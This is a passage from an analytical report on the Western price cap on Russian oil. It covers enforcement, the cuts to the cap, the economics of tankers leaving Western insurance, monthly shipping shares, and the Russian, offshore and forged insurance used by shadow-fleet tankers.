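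Some of the complaints were more practical. OFSI had begun to ask clubs where their members' ships might go next, which the clubs said they could not know because charterers often decide. Britain first planned to give firms 28 days to produce itemised costs, while the US and EU allowed 30. The clubs have British staff and British-qualified lawyers in offices around the world, so a reply on day 29 could have been lawful or unlawful depending on who at the club wrote it. Britain changed its deadline after the Group objected. Clubs had also waited a long time for OFSI licences to pay claims, a delay that could be serious after an oil spill.

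The Group has an interest here, since its members lose business and pay for the checks. It gave no method for its figure of 800, and it is hard to see how it could know each owner's reasons. Some of the ships probably left because their owners sold them to buyers who never intended to use a Western club. Still, Bloomberg data published by Insurance Journal also show the decline. Only 16% of Russian cargoes had Group cover in April 2024, the lowest share since at least the start of 2023.

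American and European officials, by contrast, thought the price cap had cut Russia's revenue while keeping oil flowing and avoiding a price shock, according to gCaptain's *Western insurers say Russian oil price cap pushing more ships*. Lloyd's List's *‘Leaky’ Russia oil price cap being ‘breached left and right’* reported that RUSI had told the parliamentary inquiry the cap was working better than sceptics suggested, while Lloyd's of London had described how hard and costly it was for insurers to apply.

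These positions can be reconciled. If avoiding the cap costs Russia money, for example because it has to buy old tankers, then its revenue can fall even while most cargoes escape the rules. That doesn't show that revenue fell by much, and the officials' claim needs more evidence than the fact that oil kept moving. The clubs were right on the narrower question of whether an insurer can verify a price, which the officials' answer did not address.

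### Few penalties

Western firms have paid very little for breaking these rules. In April 2025 OFSI fined Svarog Shipping & Trading, a company registered in the UK, £5,000 for an "information offence". OFSI's *Svarog Penalty* (2025) describes the fine as the first of its kind. Svarog had missed a deadline to answer OFSI's questions and replied only after OFSI contacted its auditors, according to *OFSI imposes a monetary penalty for sanctions breaches*, a note from the London law firm Gherson. The fine was not for serving oil above the cap, and it isn't clear that the questions were about the cap. No Western insurer seems to have been publicly fined for covering a cargo that sold above it.

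Reports of suspected breaches have been more common. OFSI was receiving about two a month, some of them about insurers, according to TradeWinds' *Insurers and shipping company reported for suspected oil price cap breaches* (2025). The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group that tracks Russia's fuel exports, alleged that eight tankers with British P&I insurance had carried crude above the cap in the last three months of 2023. It estimated that the shipments earned Russia an extra £87 million, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK-insured tankers allegedly ship Russian oil above price cap violating EU/G7 sanctions* (2024).

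Even if CREA is right about the prices, the clubs may not be liable, because OFSI has promised not to act against those with attestations on file and some evidence of checks. The near-absence of fines is therefore hard to interpret. It is consistent both with insurers obeying the rules and with many of them accepting false attestations in good faith.

The US Treasury mostly targeted ships and their owners. From October 2023 it designated tankers that had carried oil above the cap while using American services. A designated ship loses business whatever its papers contain, so the threat of designation put pressure on owners whom a fine on an insurer would not have affected.

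### From $60 to $44.10

The coalition set the cap on crude at $60 a barrel in December 2022. In February 2023 it added caps of $100 for expensive products such as diesel and $45 for cheap ones such as fuel oil. The crude cap then stayed the same for more than two and a half years, although the price of Urals, Russia's main export grade, varied widely above and below it. Sellers could comply at the market price when Urals was below $60, but when it was well above, those who wanted Western services had to give up the difference or lie about the price.

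In July 2025 the EU agreed to replace the fixed cap with a moving one. It hoped to improve on a cap that Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025) called "largely ineffective". The new cap is 15% below the average Urals price over a rolling 22 weeks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *EU and UK announce aligned reduction of the Russian oil price cap*. The EU recalculates it every six months. The UK made the same cuts, but the United States chose to keep the original cap, as Liboreiro reported.

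| In force from | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | $60 | $60 |
| 3 September 2025 | $47.60 | $60 |
| 1 February 2026 | $44.10 | $60 |

Each cut came with a grace period for existing contracts. For instance, a cargo sold at $47.60 before February 2026 could still arrive under Western insurance until 16 April, according to OFSI's *Oil Price Cap Publication Notice* (2026).

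The formula in effect sets a price for Western services. A cap of $44.10 implies an average Urals price of about $52, so exporters who wanted a Greek ship and a London insurer had to sell their oil for roughly $8 a barrel below the market price. They could compare that discount with the cost of using the shadow fleet.

Then the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices rose. The formula would have raised the cap to $58 in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The mechanism's designers had not planned for this, and the EU did not want Russia to earn more from a war in the Gulf. It first suspended the adjustment for about a week, as Bluewin's *EU Sticks to Russia Price Cap Despite High Oil Prices* reported. The 21st package then froze the cap at $44.10 until 14 July 2027, according to White & Case's *EU adopts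 21st sanctions package against Russia*. *EU expands sanctions on Russia with extensive 21st sanctions package*, from Finland's Foreign Ministry, adds that the EU could still adjust the cap in early 2027.

The freeze made the European cap much stricter than its formula. Under the formula, a cap of $58 implies an average Urals price of about $68, and the frozen cap of $44.10 is 35% below that. Few exporters would willingly give up a third of the price for better ships and insurance. Yet KSE Institute's figures imply that tankers outside the shadow fleet still carried 30% of Russia's seaborne crude in May 2026, and many of those tankers would have had to comply with the cap. Either their customers bought at a deep discount or some of the attestations were false, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of each occurred.

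### The full ban returns

Before the Gulf crisis, the European Commission had tried to drop the price test. On 6 February 2026 it proposed a full ban on maritime services for Russian crude as part of the 20th sanctions package, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Calls for Maritime Service Ban Targeting Russia's Shadow Tanker Fleet* (2026). Under the ban, an EU insurer would again need to know only where the oil came from.

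Sweden and Finland led the campaign for a full ban. Liboreiro wrote that they argued it would raise Russia's costs, reduce the use of falsified documents and make life easier for EU companies. He quoted Isaac Levi of CREA, who thought the cap had failed because of weak enforcement, poor design and widespread evasion, and that a full ban was effectively inevitable. McWilliams thought the risk to the oil market had become small because supplies were no longer as tight as in 2022. That was a fair judgement in February, but it no longer held a few weeks later.

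Greece and Malta, which both have large shipping interests, objected that a ban would merely push more of the trade onto shadow tankers. Their shipowners stood to lose lawful trade, but the objection has some merit. A ban ends false attestations because it makes attestations unnecessary, but it also removes the last reason for a Russian exporter to use a well-insured ship. Alexander Brandt, a sanctions lawyer at Reed Smith, had warned of the same danger when the Commission proposed the ban.

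EU sanctions need the agreement of all member states, so the two countries could block the plan. The 20th package, which the EU adopted on 23 April, contains "the basis for a future maritime services ban", according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The ban would cover refined products as well as crude and is tied to coordination with the G7 and the other members of the price cap coalition, but it has no starting date. The Maritime Executive's *EU Defers its Plan to Fully Ban Maritime Services for Russian Oil* (2026) describes the ban as postponed indefinitely.

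Coordination has become harder since then, because it requires Washington, which kept the higher cap and has been easing some of its restrictions. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), from July, lists the price freeze and more ships but no services ban. The ban still has no starting date, and a Greek tanker with a London insurer may carry Russian crude to India if someone attests that it sold for $44.10 or less.

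## When a tanker owner gains by giving up Western insurance

Urals crude averaged about $71 a barrel at Primorsk in March 2026 (Lin, 2026, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*). An exporter who hired that Greek tanker and honestly kept to the $44.10 cap gave up about $27 a barrel. A tanker without Western cover would have let the exporter sell at the market price, but someone had to buy the ship, run it with weaker insurance and risk sanctions.

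### The condition for leaving

Giving up Western cover pays if the extra money from a year's cargoes exceeds the cost of the ship and of the sanctions risk:

barrels per voyage × (market price − cap − extra cost per barrel) × voyages per year > yearly cost of the ship + expected yearly loss from sanctions

The extra cost per barrel includes higher freight rates, transfers to other ships at sea and any discount buyers want for handling riskier oil. The expected loss is the chance that a government designates the ship in a given year, multiplied by what designation would cost the owner.

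If a tanker carries 700,000 barrels, the market price is $70 a barrel, the cap is $60 and the extra cost is $5, the owner gains $3.5 million per voyage. Six voyages a year would bring in $21 million, enough to repay a $40 million tanker in about two years, before running costs.

When the market price is below the cap, the formula should count the gap between them as zero, because Western-insured ships can carry the oil at the market price. A ship that gives up Western insurance still bears the extra cost.

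The exporter can also use a Western-insured ship and lie about the price, which avoids the extra cost and the need to buy a tanker. Where checks are weak, the formula will predict that more tankers give up Western insurance than actually do.

### How the exporter, the trader and the owner share the gain

The shipowner doesn't sell the oil, so the $3.5 million goes first to the exporter or the trader, and the owner gets a share only through higher freight. The parties gain jointly if the condition above is met, but an independent owner gains only if the extra freight covers the cost of the ship and the risk. If one group controls the oil, the trading company and the tanker, the split is mostly a matter of internal accounting.

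In an honest sale under the price cap, the refinery gets the discount. An exporter who stops using Western services keeps that money, except for any discount the refinery can still negotiate. The refinery's bargaining position changes quickly. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, the discount on Russian crude shrank by $5 a barrel in the first week of March 2026, after the Gulf war had cut other supplies.

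Traders can keep a large part of the price because exporters under sanctions need someone else's name on the contract. Dodonov and colleagues found that one company in the United Arab Emirates, Redwood Global Supply, handled 37% of Russia's crude exports in June 2026 and 24% in July. Outsiders can't see how much such a company passes back to the producer.

The owner's share is easier to observe. On 6 August 2026, a medium-sized tanker (an Aframax) carrying crude from Ust-Luga, a Russian Baltic port, to Sikka in India earned about $88,000 a day after voyage costs, against $73,700 on the global index (Lin, 2026). The difference is about $5 million a year. Owners with Western insurance can earn this premium too, because it applies to the Russian trade in general. Greek shipping companies have earned at least $3.8 billion from Russian oil since July 2023, according to the Azerbaijani news report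 *Греческие судоходные компании заработали почти $4 млрд на перевозке российской нефти* (Vesti.az, 2026). An owner thinking of giving up Western insurance therefore has to compare the shadow trade with carrying Russian oil with Western insurance, which is fairly lucrative.

### The example with observed prices

Tankers made 787 crude voyages from Russian ports in the first four months of 2026 and carried about 593 million barrels, according to Signal Ocean data in maritimes.gr's *Russian Crude Exports* (2026). The average cargo was about 750,000 barrels, close to the 730,000 barrels (roughly 100,000 tons) that the tanker from Athens loaded at Primorsk. A round trip from the Baltic to India takes two months, so a tanker can make six a year.

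The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Görög hajómágnások milliárdokat kerestek az orosz árnyékflotta kiépítésén* (2026) reports that German owners sold 11 tankers into the shadow fleet for about $190 million, or about $17 million each. If a buyer spreads that price over four years and spends a little under $4 million a year on crew and upkeep, the ship costs about $8 million a year. The running costs are an assumption, and a buyer would probably pay more for the ship in a strong freight market.

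The extra cost per barrel is the hardest figure to estimate. When Greek owners pulled back in October 2025, freight from the Baltic to India rose above $8 million a cargo and some owners asked for $10 million, according to UNITED24 Media's *Greek tankers reportedly abandon Russian oil trade*. The $2 million difference is about $2.70 a barrel, so an allowance of $5 leaves some room for the other costs.

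| Case | Urals price | Gain per voyage | Gain per year | Yearly ship cost plus expected sanctions loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $71.25 | $16.2m | $97m | $8m |
| July 2026 | $52.93 | $2.8m | $16.8m | $8m |
| July 2026, high risk of designation | $52.93 | $2.8m | $16.8m | $16.5m |
| February 2026, price below the cap | $39.17 | −$3.7m | −$21.9m | $8m |

At March's price, one voyage nearly pays for the ship. Nobody could count on that price for four years, so a cautious buyer would give more weight to a month like July. Giving up Western insurance is still profitable then, but the gain depends heavily on the oil price. Dodonov and colleagues put the average price of Urals in July at about $57, and at that price the yearly gain would double to about $35 million.

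The high-risk case assumes that the owner has a 50% chance each year of losing the ship's whole value to designation. This adds $8.5 million to the yearly cost and raises the Urals price at which leaving Western insurance breaks even from about $51 to about $53, almost exactly July's average. The assumption is pessimistic, since some designated tankers keep working. Even at this level of risk, designation deters owners mainly when the price is close to the cap. The same risk would hardly have mattered in March, when the yearly gain was almost six times the cost.

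February's result looks like a strong reason against giving up Western insurance only for someone who has not yet bought a ship. It probably also understates the gain from using a shadow tanker. The Urals prices here exclude freight, so a buyer who expects to pay more for shipping will already have bid less for the oil. The formula therefore counts part of the $5 twice. It also leaves out the ordinary freight that the tanker earns.

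### Where the ships came from

Many owners sold old tankers to buyers who did not need Western insurance, while most did not cancel the insurance on tankers they meant to keep. Buyers with Russian backing systematically acquired ageing tankers from Western owners, and Greek owners sold 55% of them, according to Népszava.

Buyer and seller could both profit from such a sale. Oil majors are reluctant to hire old tankers, so a ship more than fifteen years old has few profitable years left in the mainstream trade. A buyer planning to carry Russian crude could outbid scrapyards and other buyers because it could earn back the purchase price in a year or two. The Western seller received the higher price without carrying any Russian oil.

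The purchases continued after governments began to sanction individual ships. In 2025, the shipbroker BRS thought Western sanctions might have led shadow operators to buy more old ships from mainstream owners (S&P Global, 2025). By early 2026, shadow operators were looking for tankers aged 17 to 19 that no government had yet sanctioned, according to brokers cited by Lin (2026). Dodonov and colleagues found that 93% of the 154 shadow tankers that loaded Russian oil in July 2026 were more than 15 years old.

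The shift began almost at once. Lee (2023), in *Russia is increasingly using its own tankers to beat EU sanctions*, reported that within six weeks of the cap, European-owned tankers' share of cargoes from Russia's main western ports had fallen from about half to 30%, while Russian ships' share had risen from 22% to 35%. The rest of the shift took longer. Dodonov and colleagues show that shadow tankers carried about 0.4 million barrels of crude a day in April 2022, 1.5 million that December and 3.0 million in May 2024. Since then the figure has moved between 2.0 and 3.1 million without a clear upward trend.

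This is roughly what we would expect from the condition. When the oil price is far above the cap, buyers keep acquiring tankers until suitable ships become expensive or the remaining cargoes are not worth the risk. If the gap then closes, owners have already paid for their ships and will keep them at sea as long as freight covers the running costs. They may also be unable to return to Western insurance, because a Group club can refuse an old or designated tanker. A low oil price can therefore prevent new purchases, but it does much less to take ships already bought out of the trade. In February 2026, with Urals below the cap, shadow tankers still carried 2.3 million barrels of crude a day.

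### A discount compared with a limit on volume

Shortly before the cap began, Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro (2022) estimated in *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* what Russia would lose under two policies. The first removes a fixed share of Russian exports from the market. The second lets Russia sell as much as it likes, but only at a fixed percentage below the world price. The G7's fixed cap differed from both, though the EU's later formula of 15% below the average price of Urals is fairly close to the second.

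Their model has a world demand for oil, a supply from other countries and a supply from Russia built up from the costs of individual oil fields. If sanctions remove a share α of Russia's exports, the world price rises by approximately

e^(ξα) − 1, where ξ = y ÷ [(1 − y) × εS − εD]

Here y is the share of world supply that Russia exports, 7.5 million of 99 million barrels a day. The two elasticities measure how strongly other producers (εS) and consumers (εD) respond to price. The first-year assumptions are that other producers cannot respond at all and that a 1% price rise cuts demand by only 0.125%. Removing 20% of Russia's exports would then raise the world price by about 13%, so Russia would make up much of its loss through the higher price of the barrels it still sold. After the first year, producers and consumers respond more, and the price would rise by less than 3%.

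A discount doesn't let Russia recover its loss in this way. Most Russian fields are cheap to run once drilled, so in the model Russia keeps pumping in the first year until the discount reaches about 75%. Below that level, world supply and prices stay the same, and money moves from Russia to the countries that buy its oil. The paper compares the policy to a successful buyers' cartel. The table gives Russia's losses in millions of dollars a day.

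| Policy | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on volume, first year | 57 | 99 | 212 |
| Limit on volume, later years | 100 | 158 | 284 |
| Discount, first year | 152 | 229 | 381 |
| Discount, later years | 152 | 228 | 379 |

The abstract gives 62 rather than 57 for the smallest limit on volume, but this doesn't change the comparison. A 20% discount costs Russia well over twice as much in the first year as a 20% cut in volume, and importers gain from the discount. In later years, Russia would start to produce less at a discount of about 45%, because new fields would no longer repay the cost of finding and developing them.

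Wachtmeister and colleagues assume the policy is complete and enforced, which they acknowledge is an important limitation. They also warn that Russia might refuse to export at the discounted price, which would turn the discount into a limit on volume. The shadow fleet gave Russia a better option than refusing, because Russia could use it to export at close to the market price and pay only the cost of evasion.

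A loss of $152 million a day on 7.5 million barrels is about $20 a barrel, which at a 20% discount implies a world price of about $101. Anyone who can avoid the discount on a cargo of 730,000 barrels gains nearly $15 million, before extra costs. Russia's loss from the discount is therefore also the reward for evading it. A limit on volume would tempt evaders too, since each barrel above the limit would otherwise earn nothing.

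The discount can still hurt Russia even if many exports evade it. If 70% of the exports in the model escaped the discount at a cost of $5 a barrel, Russia would lose about $72 million a day, including what it spent on evasion. That is less than half the loss under full enforcement but more than the first-year loss from a 20% cut in volume. The result depends heavily on the cost of evasion, which should fall once Russia has its ships.

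### Products, ports and months

If owners give up Western insurance because oil sells above the price cap, they should tend to keep it where the price is close to the cap or below it. Refined products fit this pattern well. In July 2026 Russian diesel sold for about $100 a barrel, the same as its cap, and fuel oil sold for about $32 against a cap of $45, according to Dodonov and colleagues. Owners had little or nothing to gain on price by leaving, and Group-insured tankers carried 77% of Russia's refined products that month, against 32% of its crude.

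There is a similar difference between ports. Group-insured tankers carried 64% of the crude from the Black Sea in July and 42% from the Baltic, but only 8% from the Pacific. The main Pacific grade sold for about $67 a barrel, $10 more than Urals. Voyages from the Pacific ports to China are also short, so a tanker can make many more each year. Both facts favour giving up Western insurance, although buyers in China may prefer Chinese ships for other reasons. All the ports faced the same cap, war and American policy in July, so comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing different months.

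The monthly figures are less tidy. S&P Global, a data company, tracks the share of Russian crude carried by G7-linked tankers, meaning those flagged, owned or operated in the G7 or allied countries, or insured by a Western club. Dodonov and colleagues count only tankers insured by the Group. Their figures marked "about" below are calculated from the volumes in their chart.

| Month | Urals at Primorsk | EU cap | Crude on G7-linked tankers | Crude on Group-insured tankers |
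|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | mostly below $60 | $60 | 39.1% | – |
| July 2025 | mostly below $60 | $60 | 37.3% | – |
| August 2025 | – | $60 | 23.1% | – |
| September 2025 | $56.54 | $47.60 | 31.2% | 26% |
| October 2025 | $52.41 | $47.60 | 27.5% | 26% |
| November 2025 | $49.49 | $47.60 | 24.4% | 21% |
| December 2025 | mostly below $40 | $47.60 | 27.1% | 24% |
| January 2026 | mostly below $40 | $47.60 | 23.0% | 20% |
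| February 2026 | $39.17 | $44.10 | 29.2% | 30% |
| March 2026 | $71.25 | $44.10 | 20.3% | about 18% |
| April 2026 | $90.40 | $44.10 | 29.4% | 25% |
| May 2026 | $86.55 | $44.10 | 33.2% | about 27% |
| June 2026 | $60.30 | $44.10 | 34.4% | about 35% |
| July 2026 | $52.93 | $44.10 | 36.2% | 32% |
| September 2026 | – | $44.10 | 29.2% | – |
| October 2026 | – | $44.10 | 24.2% | – |

The two series mostly rise and fall together, so the swings are probably real. They don't necessarily show owners giving up Western insurance, because a ship can leave the Russian trade and keep its cover. For example, the Western share falls when a Greek tanker goes to load in Brazil and a shadow tanker carries the Russian cargo it would have taken.

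June 2025 and March 2026 fit the condition. In June 2025 Urals was mostly below the $60 cap, so Western ships could carry it legally at the market price, and their share was the highest in 19 months. In March 2026 the price rose far above the cap and their share fell by nine points. August 2025 also fits if owners were anticipating the lower cap. S&P Global's *Greek tankers lead G7 exodus from Russia as EU lowers price cap* (2025) reports that Greek owners left the Russian trade as a precaution before it took effect.

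The price explains less of the owners' choices in the following months. Urals was about $5 above the new cap in October 2025, yet Greek owners loaded 23.3 million barrels, up from 19.1 million in September, according to S&P Global. Some may have been using the grace period for older contracts. In November the price dropped almost to the cap, which should have brought Western ships back, but S&P Global reported that Greek loadings fell to 12.2 million barrels.

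The likely reason is that on 22 October the United States had sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, which export more than half of Russia's seaborne crude, and given their customers until 21 November to stop dealing with them. Only three of the 65 cargoes loaded in the first 16 days of November were on Greek-owned ships, according to preliminary data in Windward's *Greece-Owned Tankers Exit Russia Crude Trades Ahead of U.S. Sanctions Deadline*. These owners stayed away mainly because of which companies sold the oil, rather than because of its price.

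The price should have favoured Western ships again in January 2026. They carried about 32% of Russia's crude in the first two weeks, according to Lin (2026), but only 23% over the whole month. The United States had taken control of Venezuela's oil exports and moved them to mainstream tankers, and the global index of Aframax earnings rose from about $48,000 a day on 8 January to $83,000 on 27 January. Owners who could earn that much elsewhere had less reason to go to Russia, even for a lawful cargo.

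### The Gulf war and the American waiver

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raised the price of oil and the demand for tankers, and led Washington to relax its own sanctions. In mid-March the US Treasury issued a 30-day waiver for Russian oil already at sea, followed by further waivers on 17 April and 18 May. According to Lin (2026), in *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption*, the waivers suspended the American $60 cap for this oil and let designated tankers deliver it. The EU and the UK did not follow, so their $44.10 cap still applied to a Greek owner or a London club.

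The March data alone can't separate the effects of the higher price and the waiver, because both should have lowered the Western share. The higher price made leaving Western insurance more profitable, and the waiver made shadow tankers less risky to use.

In April and May, however, the share rose to 29.4% and then 33.2% while Urals was at about twice the European cap. *G7 tankers help Russia lift April crude exports amid soft sanctions enforcement* (Lin, 2026) linked April's increase to signs that Western authorities would enforce their rules less strictly. Owners may well have drawn that conclusion from the waivers, though the waivers' direct legal effect was much smaller. The final waiver covered only oil loaded by 17 April, according to *Американская лицензия на ряд сделок с российской нефтью прекратила действие* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT. It therefore did not cover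 the cargoes that Greek tankers loaded in May, and the Western share kept rising after it expired on 17 June.

Dodonov and colleagues' figures suggest another explanation, that the shadow fleet had few ships to spare. Between March and June, the crude on Group-insured tankers rose from about 0.7 to 1.5 million barrels a day, while the amount on shadow tankers stayed at about 2.9 million. Ukrainian attacks had damaged Russia's refineries, leaving more crude to export, and Western-insured ships carried almost all of the increase. Shadow tankers had been tied up for some time in slow deliveries and transfers at sea, and Perkins and Washington (2025) had already described a growing bottleneck.

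An exporter with more oil than ships has to offer higher freight rates. The rate for a Suezmax, a tanker somewhat larger than an Aframax, from Novorossiysk on the Black Sea to western India rose from about $64 a ton in February to $73 in May. On a cargo of 140,000 tons, the increase earns the owner another $1.3 million. The condition for giving up Western insurance assumes that a shadow tanker is available, but in the spring of 2026 there often wasn't one.

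Better freight rates explain why owners wanted these cargoes, but not how they complied with the cap. Some sellers may have moved part of the oil price into the freight bill, a practice Lin also describes, but in May this could have accounted for only part of the $42 a barrel by which Urals exceeded the European cap. The assessed freight on that route was about $10 a barrel, and hiding the whole gap on a cargo of 730,000 barrels would have meant adding $31 million to the freight bill. The other possibilities are very large discounts to buyers, false attestations and cargoes outside the European rules, such as exempt oil from the Sakhalin-2 project.

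Kazakh oil is another possible source of error, because much of it leaves through Novorossiysk and is not subject to the cap. In Signal Ocean's figures for January to April, Western operators accounted for 38% of voyages from Russian ports, or 26% without the Kazakh crude. S&P Global's shares for those four months average about 25%, so Kazakh oil probably doesn't explain its results.

By July the oil price had become a more plausible reason for the high Western share. Urals fell as low as $39.72 on 2 July, during a truce in the Gulf, so some oil could be sold at the market price without exceeding the cap. The price was above $61 again by 7 August, after the peace agreement collapsed.

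The Western share then fell to 29.2% in September and 24.2% in October, according to Kommersant's *Танкеры меняют флаги* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on S&P Global's data. Oil was expensive again, with Brent, the main international benchmark, near $106 in mid-October (Fitzgerald, *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*, 2026). High prices would favour shadow tankers, but at least two other changes also favoured them.

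Ukraine began drone attacks on shipping in the Sea of Azov on 6 July and extended them to the Black Sea on 15 July, according to MarineLink's *Dirty Tanker Vessel Loadings Drop 62%* (2026). S&P Global's *Russian August crude exports fall on month amid Black Sea attacks* (2026) reports that crude exports from Russia's Black Sea ports fell by 55% in August. Group-insured ships had been carrying most of the crude from those ports. A fall of that size would lower their share of Russia's total crude exports by about three percentage points even if owners elsewhere behaved as before.

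The extra war-risk premium for loading oil in the Black Sea also rose, from 90 cents a barrel at the end of 2025 to $2.90 by 21 September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian diesel exports via the Black Sea fall to zero* (2026). By 6 November it was $5, or about $3.7 million on a cargo of 730,000 barrels. Only one Greek-operated tanker carried Russian crude from the Black Sea in October.

Freight rates also changed. In October a Suezmax carrying Russian crude from the Baltic to India earned $46,300 a day less than the global index, twice the gap in September. Four Greek Aframaxes and four Greek Suezmaxes left Russian routes for better-paid work, and Greek loadings fell by more than half in a month, to 8.3 million barrels. Analysts at a Russian price agency told Kommersant that the departures might be temporary and that they had seen no sign of exporters struggling without the Greek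 ships. Tankers with no link to the G7 carried 2.8 million barrels a day that month.

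## Who insures shadow tankers and whether the cover would pay

Tankers with no link to the G7 still need proof of insurance. India and China both belong to the Civil Liability Convention, so a tanker that brings them Russian crude has to carry a certificate. Owners who do without Western insurers get their proof from Russian companies backed by a state reinsurer, from small insurers in other countries, or from forgers, and for many ships nobody outside the trade knows which of these supplied it.

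### What KSE found in insurers' databases

In a February 2025 study, Hilgenstock and colleagues tried to find the insurer of every tanker in the world. They took the list of 14,069 tankers in service from Equasis, a public database of ships, and searched for each one in insurers' online records. Ship registries recognised 141 insurers, but only 42 of them, the 12 clubs in the International Group and 30 other companies, let outsiders search for a ship. The researchers therefore recorded tankers insured by any of the other 99 as "unknown".

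The search found an insurer for 8,935 tankers, or 63.5%. Most of the other 5,134 were small ships that may well have a local policy, but 516 were Aframaxes or larger.

Of the 415 tankers that carried Russian crude in 2024, 29.4% had Group cover, compared with 90.6% of tankers that carried only other countries' crude. Another 3.9% had a different insurer in a price-cap country, and 9.9% had an insurer elsewhere. The researchers found no insurer for the remaining 56.9%. Group cover was much rarer among the ships that carried the most Russian crude.

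| Russian crude carried in 2024 | Tankers with Group cover | Insurer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1m barrels | 54.9% | 31.7% |
| 1m to 2.5m barrels | 44.7% | 43.9% |
| 2.5m to 5m barrels | 12.1% | 69.8% |
| Over 5m barrels | 0% | 92.3% |

The table probably makes the pattern look a little neater than it was. The researchers recorded each ship's insurance in the winter after the voyages, so a tanker that carried six million barrels with Group cover, then lost it when a government designated the ship, appears in the bottom row without Group cover. The delay can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the Group's share of Russian cargoes had already fallen to 16% by April 2024. The 29.4% is a share of ships, so it isn't comparable with the 32% of Russian crude by volume that Dodonov and colleagues found on Group-insured tankers in July 2026.

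Hilgenstock and colleagues identified 502 shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in 2024 and found an insurer for only 85 of them. The other 417 may still have been insured. Ingosstrakh, which press reports describe as the most important Russian insurer of shadow tankers, and VSK, another large Russian company, do not publish lists of the ships they cover. Many of the 417 delivered to countries that ask for an insurance certificate, so they presumably had one. Some of those certificates will have come with a real policy and some will have been worthless, but nobody has published data on the proportions.

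### Russian insurers and their state reinsurer

KSE Institute's monthly counts for 2026 show Russian insurance covering a growing share of the shadow fleet. The February, May and June figures come from the March, June and July editions of its tracker, respectively, the July edition being by Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues (2026). FleetLeaks reported KSE's August figure.

| Month in 2026 | Shadow tankers found with Russian cover | Share of shadow tankers carrying Russian oil |
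|---|---|---|
| February | at least 33 | – |
| May | at least 44 | 24% |
| June | 48 of 176 | 27% |
| August | 52 of 166 | 31% |

Three companies insured nearly all of June's 48 shadow tankers: Balance Insurance covered 20, AlfaStrakhovanie 15 and Sogaz 11. Forty-two of the ships were already under sanctions from at least one government, according to *Chinese and Russian ship managers handled 56% of shadow fleet exports* (Kravtsev, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026).

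The real number of tankers with Russian cover is almost certainly higher. Lloyd's List's *Non-sanctioned Russian insurers increasingly cover Baltic transits*, which uses the insurance that ships report as they pass through the Baltic, names Soglasie as the shadow fleet's dominant insurer. Soglasie is not among the insurers in KSE's June count. Even for tankers under the Russian flag, KSE Institute (2026) could identify the insurers of only 30 of the 81, and all of those insurers were Russian. Some of the growth between February and August may therefore come from better disclosure.

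Soglasie's rise shows how quickly owners can change insurers. In KSE's study of February 2025, it was the smallest of the Russian insurers, covering five tankers aged 21 to 24. By then the United States and Britain had sanctioned Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie. Little more than a year later, Soglasie was the leading insurer in the Baltic trade, and its reported cover there grew by nearly 40% even after the EU blacklisted it. Balance Insurance, which was not yet under EU sanctions, grew by 160% from February 2026.

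It is hard to judge the quality of these companies' cover from their published records. The 90 tankers AlfaStrakhovanie insured in the 2025 study were mostly old, and 95% of the oil they were known to have carried was Russian. Thirty-two flew the Russian flag, 16 that of Barbados and 14 that of Gabon, so several foreign registries evidently accepted the company as an insurer. But only eight of the 90 had any convention certificate on record, and there was no information for the others. Absolute Insurance covered 49 small tankers and listed no Civil Liability Convention certificate for any of them, though some may have been too small to need one. AMT Insurance listed most of its policies as both valid and expired since 2023.

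The money behind Russian cover comes largely from the state. According to *Who's insuring Russia's shadow fleet?* (Wells, 2025), the insurers often pass their risk to the Russian National Reinsurance Company (RNRC), a subsidiary of Russia's central bank. In 2022 the central bank raised the RNRC's capital to 300 billion roubles (several billion dollars). Russia can always create more roubles, so the RNRC could probably pay for one very large spill. Outsiders can't see how much of each policy it reinsures, up to what limit or on what conditions. The central bank and the RNRC are both under Western sanctions, which complicates any payment to a Western claimant.

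### Small insurers, forgers and ships with no known insurer

The substitutes outside Russia vary widely in quality. KSE found 343 tankers insured by the China Shipowners Mutual Assurance Association, the large club that has since applied to join the International Group, and 90 by a South Korean club. Both are credible insurers. Less credible ones include the East of England P&I Association, which is in the Seychelles and insured 42 tankers, and a company in Guinea-Bissau that insured three. Insurers of this kind depend on their own capital and whatever reinsurance they can buy, and little about either is public. They can fail as the Chilean company did in the *Amnah* case, where the policy looked valid until somebody made a claim.

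A small insurer can also be based inside the coalition. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Maritime Mutual, a New Zealand company, had insured many tankers that carried Iranian and Russian oil. New Zealand police searched its offices, and the company denied breaking sanctions. Governments that equate Western cover with the International Group can overlook firms like this within their own borders.

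Forged insurance is the cheapest substitute for real cover. Ro Marine, a company registered in Norway, issued insurance certificates to ships. Norway's financial supervisor had never licensed it, and it used a forged licence to look genuine. A Russian in St Petersburg ran much of the business. Norwegian police have opened a criminal investigation. Nobody backed the certificates, so the first serious claim would have gone unpaid.

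Ro Marine fooled even people who checked carefully. At least one ship registry must have recognised it, because it was among KSE's 141 insurers. KSE found 67 tankers in Ro Marine's database and counted the company as an insurer in a price-cap country, so under the study's test a tanker with a Ro Marine certificate was part of the mainstream fleet. The researchers could check whether a company claimed to insure a ship, but not whether it had any money.

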